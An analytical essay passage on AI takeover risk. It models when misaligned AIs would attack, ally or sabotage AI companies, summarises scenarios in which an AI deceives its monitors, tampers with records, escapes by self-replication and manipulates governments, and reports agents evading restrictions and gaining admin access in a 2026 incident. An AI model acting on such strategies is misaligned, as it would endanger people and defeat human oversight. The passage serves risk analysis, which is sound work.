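Let P be a system's chance of defeating humanity, and N the number of AI systems that would then fight over the world. If they are equally strong, the system's overall chance of winning is

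P / N.

Waiting increases P, because the system has more time to gather resources, but it also increases N. In the essay's main example, P starts at 1% and doubles every year. If N starts at 1 and grows by 50% a year, the system should wait about 6.6 years, until P reaches 100%. By then it will face about 14 rivals, and its overall chance will have risen to 7%.

If the two growth rates are swapped, so that P grows by 50% a year and N doubles, the system's overall chance falls by a quarter each year. It should then attack immediately, even though it has only a 1% chance of success. The systems that improve most slowly therefore have the strongest reason to attack early. A system could also try to slow the arrival of rivals by sabotaging AI companies, or by staging a limited attack that frightened people into restricting new AI.

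The essay doubts that misaligned systems could solve this problem by forming an alliance. It gives two allies the following chances of eventually winning:

| | The other waits | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **This system waits** | 50% each | This one 10%, the other 51% |
| **This system attacks** | This one 51%, the other 10% | 20% each |

Each system does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each ends up with a 20% chance of winning instead of 50%. But this result depends on betrayal being worth slightly more than cooperation. If attacking a trusting ally gave only a 40% chance of winning, perhaps because the fight caused damage, a system should wait whenever it was more than 50% confident that its ally would wait too. A reward for informing on an ally would instead make betrayal more attractive.

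The model also assumes that no system would settle for part of the world, which is why lasting cooperation is so difficult. If some systems would accept a share, they could divide the world as Yudkowsky suggests.

Conflict between misaligned systems could help people for a while. If defeating humanity would also give the winner a decisive lead over other AI systems, those systems would have a reason to help people stop whichever one was closest to success. Aligned systems would make this coalition more dependable, because they would not turn on people as soon as that system was defeated. But people could still suffer terribly in a war between AI systems. As a last resort, people might cut off electricity and computer networks, though this would also disable the aligned systems and much of what keeps people alive.

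### Do failed attempts help people?

If weak systems attack early, people will see many failures before a success. This is reassuring only if people learn from the failures. Suppose the number of systems doubles every year and each one attacks at once with a 1% chance of success. After seven years there will have been 128 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeded is 72%. But if people improve their defences after every failure, so that each attempt is a tenth less likely to succeed than the one before, the total risk stays just below 10%, however many attempts there are.

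OpenAI had several chances to learn before the Hugging Face attack. Its own report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving each other notes in the software store |
| 26 May | Agents got around the internet restrictions, and an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access and message-board activity |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the message board, but they advised that the test did not need to stop |
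| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the store, and OpenAI took it offline after finding that they had gained administrator access |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents built a new message board |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity and connected it to the attack on Hugging Face |

OpenAI fixed the flaw that had given the agents administrator access, but it says the leaders handling incidents did not yet see the significance of the message board. The agents then found another way to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signs could have led to a faster response.

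The attack itself produced a much stronger reaction, including the pauses in training later that year. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it a major warning shot and says that it "might be the last one we get". The battle model predicts more warning shots, at least while AI systems are weak and afraid of being replaced. Systems that trusted each other enough to wait would give fewer warnings. A period without warning shots could therefore mean either that the danger had passed or that the remaining misaligned systems had become more patient.

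### Law and trade

Systems too weak to take over alone may prefer to make a deal. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2024) propose giving AI systems basic legal rights, including the rights to own property and make contracts. A system with no rights loses everything if people decide to switch it off or change its goals, so it may as well attack first. If it can earn and keep property, it has something to lose in a war.

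Supporters of this approach point out that powerful people and countries often trade with weaker ones instead of robbing them, because trade leaves them better off than fighting would. An AI system that is much more productive than people could become rich without breaking any laws. It would also need the law to protect it from other AI systems. If a society seized the property of everyone over 80, younger people would reasonably worry that they were next. An AI system that expected newer models to overtake it might have a similar reason to defend property rights.

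How much people would have to offer depends on how good the alternative is. Suppose ten misaligned systems could attack together with a 60% chance of success, the war would destroy a quarter of the world's resources, and they would divide the rest equally. Each system can expect

0.60 × 0.75 / 10 = 4.5%

of the original resources. If failure would leave them with nothing, people could buy peace by giving each system slightly more than 4.5%, or about 45% in total. If the attack had a 90% chance of success and would destroy only 5%, people would have to give up about 86%. The price would be lower if the systems disliked risk. For example, if each one valued resources in proportion to their square root, people could buy peace in the original case for about 27% of the total.

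Critics doubt that such a deal would last. As AI systems improve, people's work may become almost worthless to the systems, and people may have nothing to offer them or threaten them with. The systems could then drop the rules that protect people while keeping those that protect each other's property. History gives some support to this worry, since weaker groups have often lost their land to stronger ones even when the stronger side was divided. A misaligned system might also obey the law only until it was strong enough to break it.

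Supporters reply that people could live off investments and pensions when nobody needs their labour, as many retired people do now. But retired people can vote, and their younger relatives expect to grow old themselves. Human property would stay protected in the long run only if some powerful agents wanted to keep property rights in place.

Aligned systems could help people bargain with misaligned ones. They could check whether misaligned systems were keeping their promises and help enforce the agreement if they weren't. Because aligned systems could do much of the same work, they would also reduce how much people had to pay misaligned systems for it. They could also make human promises more credible, for example by managing funds that a misaligned system would receive only if it cooperated. Without such a guarantee, a misaligned system might expect people to delete it as soon as it was no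 longer useful.

Peaceful trade could still end in a takeover. AI systems might gradually and legally acquire nearly all the world's wealth while people became much richer than they are today. This would be a takeover if people had meant only to pay for useful software and found decades later that they could no longer change any important decision.

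## How might a world with both kinds develop, and could it last?

In a mixed world, races, deterrence and bargaining would all happen at once, and we learn little about how they would interact by calculating each one separately. Some forecasters therefore write scenarios that follow events month by month until one side wins or the sides reach a settlement.

### Two endings from one vote

In the fictional scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an American company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 by September 2027. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, but it is misaligned and secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Agent-3, a weaker model that monitors it, notices that Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks when random noise is added to its workings, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage them. Every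 clue could have an innocent explanation, and a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind. In October, a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story then splits into two endings.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins the government's trust, mostly by giving excellent advice. After the end of 2027, people probably have no real chance of regaining control. DeepCent's AI is also misaligned, with different goals from Agent-5's, but the two agree to support each other against humans. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace their AI systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It serves the two AIs, though people think it will serve both countries. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological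 weapons, because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. The rivalry between the two AIs never helps people, because both would rather make a deal than fight and nobody has an aligned system strong enough to expose them.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 communicate secretly. Researchers then question isolated copies, whose contradictory answers give OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it has to reason in readable English, so it can't plot without someone noticing. Safer-1 makes AI research 20 times faster, whereas Agent-4 made it 70 times faster, so the alignment tax is very high. OpenBrain can accept this slower pace because the President makes other American companies sell it most of their computing power, which raises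 its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. By early 2028, researchers have used Safer-1 to build an aligned successor.

China's leaders suspect that their own AI is misaligned, but they can't slow down without falling further behind. They choose a quick alignment method that seems promising, and it fails. The world now has an aligned American superintelligence, Safer-4, and a misaligned Chinese one, DeepCent-2. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China and asks what it would get for betraying the country. Safer-4's side is stronger, so it gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells China only about a peace treaty. The two AIs design another AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the real deal, and in 2030 they help overthrow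 the Chinese government.

The outcome is largely decided before the two superintelligences negotiate. It depends on catching Agent-4, having enough spare computing power to make up for the alignment tax, and finding a working alignment method within a few months. Kokotajlo and colleagues call these technical assumptions optimistic and do not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan. Even this ending leaves a committee of perhaps ten to twenty people in control of the most powerful AI, and they could use it to keep power permanently.

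### Three close rivals and an escape

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two main assumptions of *AI 2027*. In the new scenario, two other American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The scenario also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent.

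Competition makes the companies rush their products to market. A hospital network uses one of NeuroMorph's models to update its software, and the model removes a safety check to save time, which leads to four patients' deaths. NeuroMorph responds by raising the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris builds on NeuroMorph's research, and its own model, Elara-3, turns out mostly aligned. Because more companies are near the front, there is a wider variety of powerful AI systems, and the AI Futures Project is uncertain whether this helps people overall.

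Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its goals, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. At DeepCent, the copy joins forces with the company's own misaligned AI, later called Deep-2. In the United States, the government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other's alignment. Elara-3 has an advantage because its claims about itself are true, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and tries to make Elara-3 look suspicious. Human experts can't be sure about either system, but they judge that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. Elaris gets most of OpenBrain's computing power.

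By then, Agent-4 has copied itself onto computers around the world, and more than a dozen governments soon start using it. Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain access to many countries' weapons, but they estimate that a takeover attempt would have only a 10% chance of success. They expect to fall behind as Elara-3 improves, so they try to turn countries against each other while they still can. Iran attacks an Elaris data centre with drones. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further, and the misaligned AIs don't get the world war they need.

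They offer Elara-3 a deal instead. People will keep Earth, Deep-2 will get half of space, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 will get a quarter each, with Elara-3 taking its share on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 tells the White House, which accepts.

These terms are surprisingly generous to the weaker side. If the Americans cared only about how much of space they got, refusing would give them about a 90% chance of getting all of it, minus whatever a war destroyed. They should then accept a quarter only if war would destroy more than 72% of the total value, since

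0.90 × (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.25.

In the scenario, Elara-3 and the people it represents would rather accept a small share of space than risk mass death, while the misaligned AIs care little about Earth and are more willing to gamble. An aligned system's concern for people can therefore weaken its negotiating position, even when the system would probably win a war.

This ending is not a takeover, because people do not permanently lose power to AI systems. But if the value of the future is roughly proportional to how much of space people can use, they lose three-quarters of that value. Carlsmith's argument leaves out this kind of loss because his catastrophe premise applies only after AI systems have disempowered humanity.

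### Copies that nobody controls

Agent-4's escape is an example of rogue replication, which METR analysed in 2024. In rogue replication, misaligned copies of an AI survive outside any developer's control, so shutting down the original model does not remove them. In the scenario, Agent-4 at first treats copying itself out of OpenBrain as a last resort, because an escaped copy on its own would have little computing power, no powerful allies and no innocent explanation if caught. The copies become much more dangerous when governments run them on national data centres and let them help control weapons.

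A simple calculation shows why willing hosts matter. Suppose rogue copies earn enough money to increase their number by a fraction g each month, and the authorities then shut down a fraction s of them. Each month the number of copies is multiplied by

(1 + g) × (1 − s).

If the monthly growth rate g is 20%, the authorities have to shut down more than about 17% of the copies each month to make the population shrink. If they shut down 20% a month, a thousand copies would fall to about 610 after a year. But if a friendly government protects 500 of the original thousand, those would grow to about 4,500 while the rest fall to about 310. The total would grow because the authorities can't reach the protected copies, even though the same shutdown rate would have shrunk the population if applied everywhere.

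| Share shut down each month | Copies after a year, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 8,900 |
| 10% | 2,500 |
| 20% | 610 |
| 20%, but half the copies are protected | 4,800 |

These figures are invented. The growth could not continue forever, because the copies would run out of computers or ways to earn money. Even a large population of copies might have only a tiny share of the world's computing power, which may be enough to run a fraud but too little to keep up with the best aligned systems.

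In the scenario, the United States tries to reduce the number of hosts by offering other countries a share of 15% of its AI computing power and access to Elara-3. In return, those countries must let American inspectors search their large data centres for Agent-4. Many countries accept, but others refuse because they don't want to depend on the United States. The inspections rely on a way of recognising Agent-4 that it can't easily defeat, and the AI Futures Project thinks it quite possible that no such method would exist by then.

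### A coherent story can still be improbable

A scenario can show that a series of events is coherent without showing that it is likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote theirs by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and started again many times. They did a lot of research, but admit that "much of this is guesswork". They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for superhuman AI, but their median forecast was later.

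Each added step lowers the chance that the whole story comes true, as with Carlsmith's premises, although the extra detail may make it more convincing. If ten steps each have an 80% chance of following from the earlier ones, the whole sequence has only an 11% chance. But other sequences could lead to the same ending. For example, Agent-4 might escape without any Chinese hackers.

Steven, who wrote the later scenario, followed the branch where the treaty holds, partly because it was easier to model. He thinks the treaty could have broken down and led to a world war. He is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, which is partly why Elaris succeeds. Kokotajlo thinks the story may be a little too fast and too optimistic, though he has often seen similar events happen in the team's role-playing exercises. He adds that the United States might have kept racing and won outright.

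All three stories end with an AI called Consensus-1 enforcing a settlement:

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Close rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that settle | Two misaligned | One aligned, one misaligned | One aligned, two misaligned |
| Who gets space | The misaligned AIs | Mostly the United States and its allies | The misaligned AIs get 75%, the United States and its allies 25% |
| What happens to people | Nearly all die | They survive under an American-led government | They survive under an American-led government |

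This repetition is weak evidence that real AI systems would settle their differences in the same way. Steven took the idea from *AI 2027* after two other endings ran into problems, and he isn't sure whether this reflects something about the world or his own lack of imagination. The settlements end differently for people, who survive in the two stories where an aligned system is among the strongest parties and die in the one where none is.

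### Can people share power with systems that want more?

In his 2021 report, Carlsmith writes that people and misaligned systems might reach a compromise to share power, but that a world that needs one is already in dire trouble. A system with long-term objectives would still have an incentive to gain more power after signing an agreement.

People routinely work with others who don't share their goals. Carlsmith gives the example of a company hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. It is usually enough for the company to pay Bob for his work and keep him away from its bank account. But if Bob becomes a brilliant hacker, the same precautions may fail without anyone noticing. Similarly, people would have to keep improving their safeguards as misaligned AI systems became more capable.

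An agreement can still last if the side that wants to break it has no good opportunity. Agent-4 and Deep-2 cooperate because neither can seize power alone, so their agreement holds only as long as they need each other. An agreement with Elara-3 would not have this protection, because Elara-3 may soon become strong enough to defeat them both.

The treaty therefore starts with crude measures. Governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the high-speed cables between many of the remaining chips, and search for hidden data centres and biological weapons. The economy suffers badly. It takes nearly a year to manufacture enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. As more of these chips come into use, betrayal becomes harder. In the similar treaty in *AI 2027*, a country that broke the agreement after 30% of its computers had been replaced would have to fight those computers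 as well as the other country.

How long shared power lasts depends on whether the risk of breakdown falls. Suppose that risk is 2% in the first year. If the yearly risk never changes, the arrangement has a 36% chance of surviving 50 years and will almost certainly fail eventually. If the risk falls steadily, halving every ten years, the arrangement has about a 74% chance of lasting forever. Carlsmith's worry that misaligned systems will want more power is therefore most serious if they keep getting new chances to take it.

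The two sides may also want different things, which would make a compromise easier to keep. Suppose people place 90% of value on Earth and 10% on the rest of space, while a misaligned AI does the reverse. Dividing everything equally would give each side half of what it wants, but giving Earth to people and space to the AI would give each side 90%. The AI would have less to offer if it needed Earth's resources immediately, or if its objectives left it unsatisfied with anything less than everything.

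Locking in a bad agreement could be as dangerous as having none. Many world leaders in the later scenario trust Consensus-1 because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, and the AIs eventually betray them. Unless people understand the enforcer's design, they cannot know whose interests it will protect. An aligned system could check the design for them, but they would need to know that the system was aligned.

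It may be safer to reach an agreement before any AI is clever enough to deceive the negotiators. *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which Kokotajlo's team describes what it thinks should happen, has the United States and China agree to prevent runaway improvement in AI. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the two countries verify each other's compliance, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. People spend the preceding decade solving alignment and spreading the benefits and power of AI more widely, while keeping the process reversible. The difficulty is getting both governments to accept such restrictions while the danger is still easy to doubt.

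### Values that care only about growth

Even if developers learn to align AI perfectly, good values may lose to values better suited to competition, a problem Carlsmith discusses in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*. He expects human workers to become uncompetitive in nearly every job eventually, but this alone does not mean that human values must lose. When a parent hires a security guard to protect a child, the guard does the work, guided by the parent's values, and the child benefits. AI systems could similarly do all the work for purposes set by human values.

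Carlsmith separates two dangers that people often confuse. The first is competition that leaves everyone worse off, as when two countries spend heavily on weapons that neither wanted to build. Both would benefit from an agreement to stop, and better technology might help them keep it. The second is a rival that wants what competition produces, and agreements are much less useful against such a rival.

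His example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A system that wanted to fill the galaxy with paperclips would not do this, and neither would one that wanted people to live there. Those two systems could agree to expand more slowly, but a locust has no reason to agree because burning resources is what it wants to do. The strategy-stealing assumption could also fail here, since good agents can copy the locust only by destroying the resources they hoped to use.

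Less extreme rivals could also gain an advantage by lying, exploiting others, or spending less time thinking about whether their values are right. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, Agent-4 encourages crime so that police forces will want its help. Elara-3 would either not consider this or ask permission first. Steven thinks the misaligned AIs would eventually have won given more time to exploit such advantages before Elara-3 overtook them.

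Carlsmith admits that his argument lets him choose whichever competitor would be hardest for good values to beat. Real competition may never produce a locust. One member of his audience suggested allowing many values and excluding only locusts. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be smaller if only a narrow range of values had a competitive advantage, but he thinks people should also examine the other possibilities.

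Defence may also be easy enough for agents with good values to survive without defeating their rivals. A commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that defending territory in space is easier than attacking it. On that estimate, leaving locusts alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average. The commenter still wants safeguards in case attack is easier, and warns that a race to launch space probes could favour less cautious agents.

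Easy defence protects only what someone already holds. Suppose two groups start from the same place and one expands 1% faster. If they agree to settle opposite halves of space, after any given time the faster group has about 50.7% of the settled volume, because volume grows with the cube of distance:

1.01³ / (1.01³ + 1) ≈ 0.507.

If aligned and misaligned systems race for the same galaxies, the faster group can reach nearly all of them first, and easy defence would then help it keep them. An early agreement on how to divide the galaxies could therefore matter much more than a small difference in speed.

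To stop locusts altogether, people would probably have to limit competition, for example by forbidding anyone to create them or by restricting military power and expansion into space. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need much of this, but he finds it frightening. The institution that enforced the limits could become a tyranny, or it could prevent people from learning and trying new ways to live. It would also need great foresight to suppress dangerous values while still letting everyone else's change.

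He thinks a world of locusts might still have some value. Locusts would probably need intelligence to build spaceships and fight rivals, and intelligent agents might be conscious. Constant competition might also produce a variety of life, as it has in nature. But nature contains a lot of suffering, and he thinks unlimited competition could turn out very badly.

### Losing influence without an attack

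People could also lose power in a world where every AI does what its owner wants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that ordinary incentives could lead people to give AI more and more influence over the main systems that run society. This could happen without any openly hostile AI or any single breakthrough that transforms what AI can do.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route to takeover. As AI becomes more capable, companies use it more widely and stop hiring people, who lose their incomes and eventually cannot afford basic necessities. Many systems contribute to this outcome and none has to intend it, so there may be no obvious moment when somebody could recognise the takeover and stop it.

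Suppose that each year people hand over a tenth of the important decisions they still make, because AI makes them faster or better. No single year's change would look dramatic, but after 20 years people would make only 12% of the decisions they started with. Aligned systems that watched for misaligned ones would find nothing to report. They might even speed up the process, because people have more reason to rely on AI they can trust.

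If a few people still controlled the systems, this would be an extreme concentration of human power instead of a takeover. Outsiders might find it hard to tell the two apart, particularly if the owners approved every recommendation their AI made.

People might keep their influence by owning the systems that replace them. But their share of the world's wealth could still shrink if they spent more of their income than AI-run organisations did. Suppose people start with 90% of all wealth, but their higher spending makes it grow three percentage points a year more slowly than the organisations' wealth. Their share falls to 50% after about 73 years, by the growth calculation used earlier for aligned and misaligned systems. Taxes on AI-run organisations could prevent this if people still had enough political power to collect them.

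*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit's, for assuming that progress in AI will be uninterrupted. It might be interrupted, because people who are losing their jobs and influence could vote for limits on AI, go on strike or attack data centres. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the four hospital deaths and growing anger about unemployment lead to protests and a new law within months. Resistance could stop the gradual loss of human power, but it could also start a conflict that misaligned systems may exploit.

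*Gradual Disempowerment* recommends limiting the growth of AI's influence and strengthening people's influence through regulation, international coordination and other major changes to society. These protections would be easier to win early, while governments still need people's labour and taxes and workers and voters therefore have the most leverage. A basic income could keep people out of poverty after AI takes their jobs, but it would not restore that leverage. People would depend on whoever paid the income, and would need another way to ensure the payments continued.

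## How much do probability estimates move?

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers to review Carlsmith's report, and most of them gave their own probabilities for his premises. Their estimates for the disempowerment premise, where aligned systems would matter most, range from far below 1% to 95%. But most of the disagreement about the overall risk comes from other premises.

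### The reviewers' credences

The questionnaire Aschenbrenner filled in asked only for rough probabilities and suggested finding them by imagining bets. For example, a respondent might imagine choosing between winning $10,000 if a ten-sided die comes up 1 and winning $10,000 if some event happens. A respondent who prefers the die gives the event less than a 10% chance.

Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects the answers, which date from 2021 to 2023. Besides the reviewers already mentioned, the table includes the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Wallace, and the AI researchers Ben Garfinkel and Neel Nanda. The last column shows what Carlsmith's own estimate becomes if we replace only his 40% for disempowerment with the reviewer's figure.

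| Reviewer | Credence for disempowerment | Reviewer's overall estimate of existential catastrophe by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate with this one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.5% | 0.00002% | 0.06% |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 5% | 5.1% |
| Levinstein | 50% | 12% | 6.4% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Nanda | 64% | 9% | 8.2% |
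| Wallace | 75% | 2% | 9.6% |
| Lifland | 80% | 30% | 10.3% |
| Kokotajlo | 95% | 65% | 12.2% |

Soares is not in the table because he combined the last few premises into one, which he gave 95%. His overall estimate was more than 77%. Two anonymous reviewers were further apart on disempowerment than most of the others. The software engineer gave it 90%, and the academic computer scientist gave it far less than 1%.

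Few of the reviewers' main objections, as Carlsmith summarises them, concern other AI systems, though Aschenbrenner's argument about competition does. Levinstein wanted the report to pay more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AIs, but his credence for disempowerment is higher than Carlsmith's. Lifland thinks the report gives too little weight to the problems caused by having many developers, which raises his estimate. The other reviewers mostly disagree with the report on other questions, such as when APS systems will arrive, whether they will seek power at all, and how well people will respond to early warnings.

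### Changing one premise

Leaving out Thorstad, replacing only Carlsmith's probability for the disempowerment premise with each reviewer's gives totals from 2.6% to 12.2%, a factor of almost five. These reviewers' own overall estimates range from 0.4% to 65%, a factor of about 160. Even if the disempowerment premise were certain, Carlsmith's total would be only 12.8%, because his other premises would still have to come true.

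A high credence for disempowerment can go with a low overall estimate. Wallace gives disempowerment 75%, but his overall estimate is 2%, partly because he thinks there is only a 10% chance that people will be able to build APS systems by 2070.

Garfinkel and Kokotajlo have the lowest and highest overall estimates in the table apart from Thorstad's. Dividing Kokotajlo's credence for each premise by Garfinkel's shows where they differ most:

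| Premise | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 30% | 77% | 2.6 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Alignment difficulty | 15% | 75% | 5.0 |
| Power-seeking | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Disempowerment | 30% | 95% | 3.2 |
| Catastrophe | 75% | 98% | 1.3 |

Multiplying the ratios gives about 107. Alignment difficulty accounts for the largest part of the gap, followed by disempowerment. If Garfinkel adopted Kokotajlo's view of disempowerment and kept the rest of his own, his estimate would rise from 0.4% to only 1.3%.

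Thorstad's total is so low mainly because he gives alignment difficulty a probability of 0.1%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%. His 2026 paper offers a reason to doubt that advanced systems would badly misread their goals. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands what people want, but a misaligned system trying to win people's trust would probably give the same answer.

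Swapping credences between people is also problematic because each credence is conditional on the earlier premises, and reviewers disagree about how likely those are. Garfinkel's 30% applies to worlds he considers 1.8% likely, while Kokotajlo's 95% applies to worlds he considers 47% likely. If the earlier premises turned out to be true, Garfinkel would have been wrong about several things at once, and he might trust his other judgements less.

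Multiplying premises together can also affect an estimate as much as any one premise does. Kokotajlo's credences multiply to 44%, but he raised his overall estimate to 65%, partly because he thinks long chains of premises make risks look too small. Garfinkel was surprised that his numbers implied only 0.4%, since he would have guessed closer to a couple of per cent. His guess was about five times higher, and moving Carlsmith's disempowerment premise from 20% to 95% raises the estimate by roughly the same factor. One commenter points out that adding ten irrelevant premises and giving each 99% instead of 100% would cut an estimate by about a tenth.

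### The superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked 21 of them to assign probabilities to the same six premises. They worked alone in September 2022, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. In May 2023 the company took the median of everyone's latest forecasts. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) compares the final figures with his own.

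| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The disempowerment premise matters most here. The superforecasters' final figures imply a 10% chance that misaligned systems will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, not far below the 14% that Carlsmith's figures imply. But they give such damage only a 5% chance of growing into a takeover, compared with Carlsmith's 40%. Replacing his 40% with their 5% cuts his overall estimate from 5.1% to 0.6%.

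Individual estimates varied widely around these medians. When the superforecasters worked alone, their credences for disempowerment ranged from about zero to 70%. The 2023 medians multiply to 0.2%, but the same group's median overall estimate was 1%. The two figures can differ because the median answer to each question can come from a different person.

Good Judgment's superforecasters also gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it did, losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. This does not directly contradict their 1% estimate, because it allows another 130 years for the catastrophe to happen.

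Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat in response to the forecasters but did not move most of the way towards their estimates. He found few of their written arguments persuasive, and he doubts that a good record on short-term questions carries over to questions about 2070. He had already expected many thoughtful people to think the risk was lower than he does. He also thinks that whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question, on which forecasters have no special authority.

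The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also found a gap between superforecasters and specialists. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was about 2%, while the domain experts' was 12%. One participant says that most of the superforecasters did not study the arguments in depth and that the participant's own group hardly argued at all.

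None of these surveys included a question about how likely takeover would be if some powerful systems were aligned and others were not. We also can't tell from the median why a superforecaster gave disempowerment a 5% chance. The forecaster may have expected aligned AI to stop the misaligned systems, or may have thought that armies and governments would be enough, or that the misaligned systems would be too weak.

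### An estimate from three worlds

We can put coexistence into the estimate directly by asking how likely each of the three worlds is and how dangerous it would be:

P(T) = P(all aligned) × P(T | all aligned) + P(mixed) × P(T | mixed) + P(all misaligned) × P(T | all misaligned).

If each of the five developers from earlier has a 50% chance of building an aligned system, the chance of a mixed world is 94% when their outcomes are independent and 19% when they are strongly correlated (an 80% chance of one shared outcome). The remaining probability is split equally between all five systems being aligned and all five being misaligned.

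Suppose that the risk of takeover is 80% if all five systems are misaligned and 2% if all are aligned. If a mixed world carries a 20% risk and the developers are independent, the total is

0.031 × 0.02 + 0.938 × 0.20 + 0.031 × 0.80 ≈ 0.21.

The table gives the totals for other assumptions.

| Risk of takeover in a mixed world | Independent developers | Strongly correlated developers |
|---|---|---|
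| 5% | 7% | 34% |
| 20% | 21% | 37% |
| 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 70% | 68% | 46% |

If developers' alignment outcomes are independent, the total probability of takeover depends almost entirely on the risk in mixed worlds, where some systems are aligned and others are not. Raising that risk from 20% to 70% adds 47 percentage points to the total. If the outcomes are strongly correlated, the same change adds only nine points, because mixed worlds are rare. So a disagreement about whether aligned systems could defend us affects the estimate much less when both people expect everyone's systems to turn out alike.

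All the inputs are guesses, including the 50% chance of success, the 80% chance of a shared outcome and the risk in each world, so the totals are not forecasts. For comparison, Carlsmith's credences imply only about a 10% risk of takeover by the route he analyzes, once APS systems are affordable and people have strong incentives to build them.

The 80% risk for an all-misaligned world is especially uncertain. The closest published figures are for the chance of takeover if alignment is much harder, calculated by multiplying each person's credences for power-seeking and disempowerment. They are about 1% for the superforecasters, 13% for Aschenbrenner, 26% for Carlsmith, 72% for Lifland and 86% for Kokotajlo. Some worlds where alignment is much harder would still contain aligned systems, so each person should presumably give a higher figure for a world with none.

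### When does variety between developers help?

The two columns agree when a mixed world has a 41% risk of takeover. To see why, let x be the chance of a mixed world and m the risk of takeover in one. Since each developer has an even chance of success, the two extremes are equally likely, and their average risk is

(0.02 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.41.

The total is therefore

P(T) = (1 − x) × 0.41 + x × m = 0.41 + x × (m − 0.41).

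Making mixed worlds more likely lowers the total risk of takeover if m is below 41% and raises it if m is above 41%. Variety between developers therefore reduces the risk only if mixed worlds are safer than the average of the two extremes.

The risk would also be 41% if we picked one of the five developers at random and let its system decide what happens to everyone. This holds however correlated the developers are, because the chosen system always has a 50% chance of being misaligned. The front-runner rule in the ten-developer example works the same way. Variety helps only if aligned systems in a mixed world do better than they would under this random choice.

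A single figure for mixed worlds covers every case from one misaligned system in five to four in five. The next table shows one way to get the 20% and the 70%.

| Misaligned systems out of five | Share of mixed worlds | Risk if defence is fairly easy | Risk if attack is fairly easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 10% | 70% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 17% | 45% | 80% |
| Average | | 20% | 70% |

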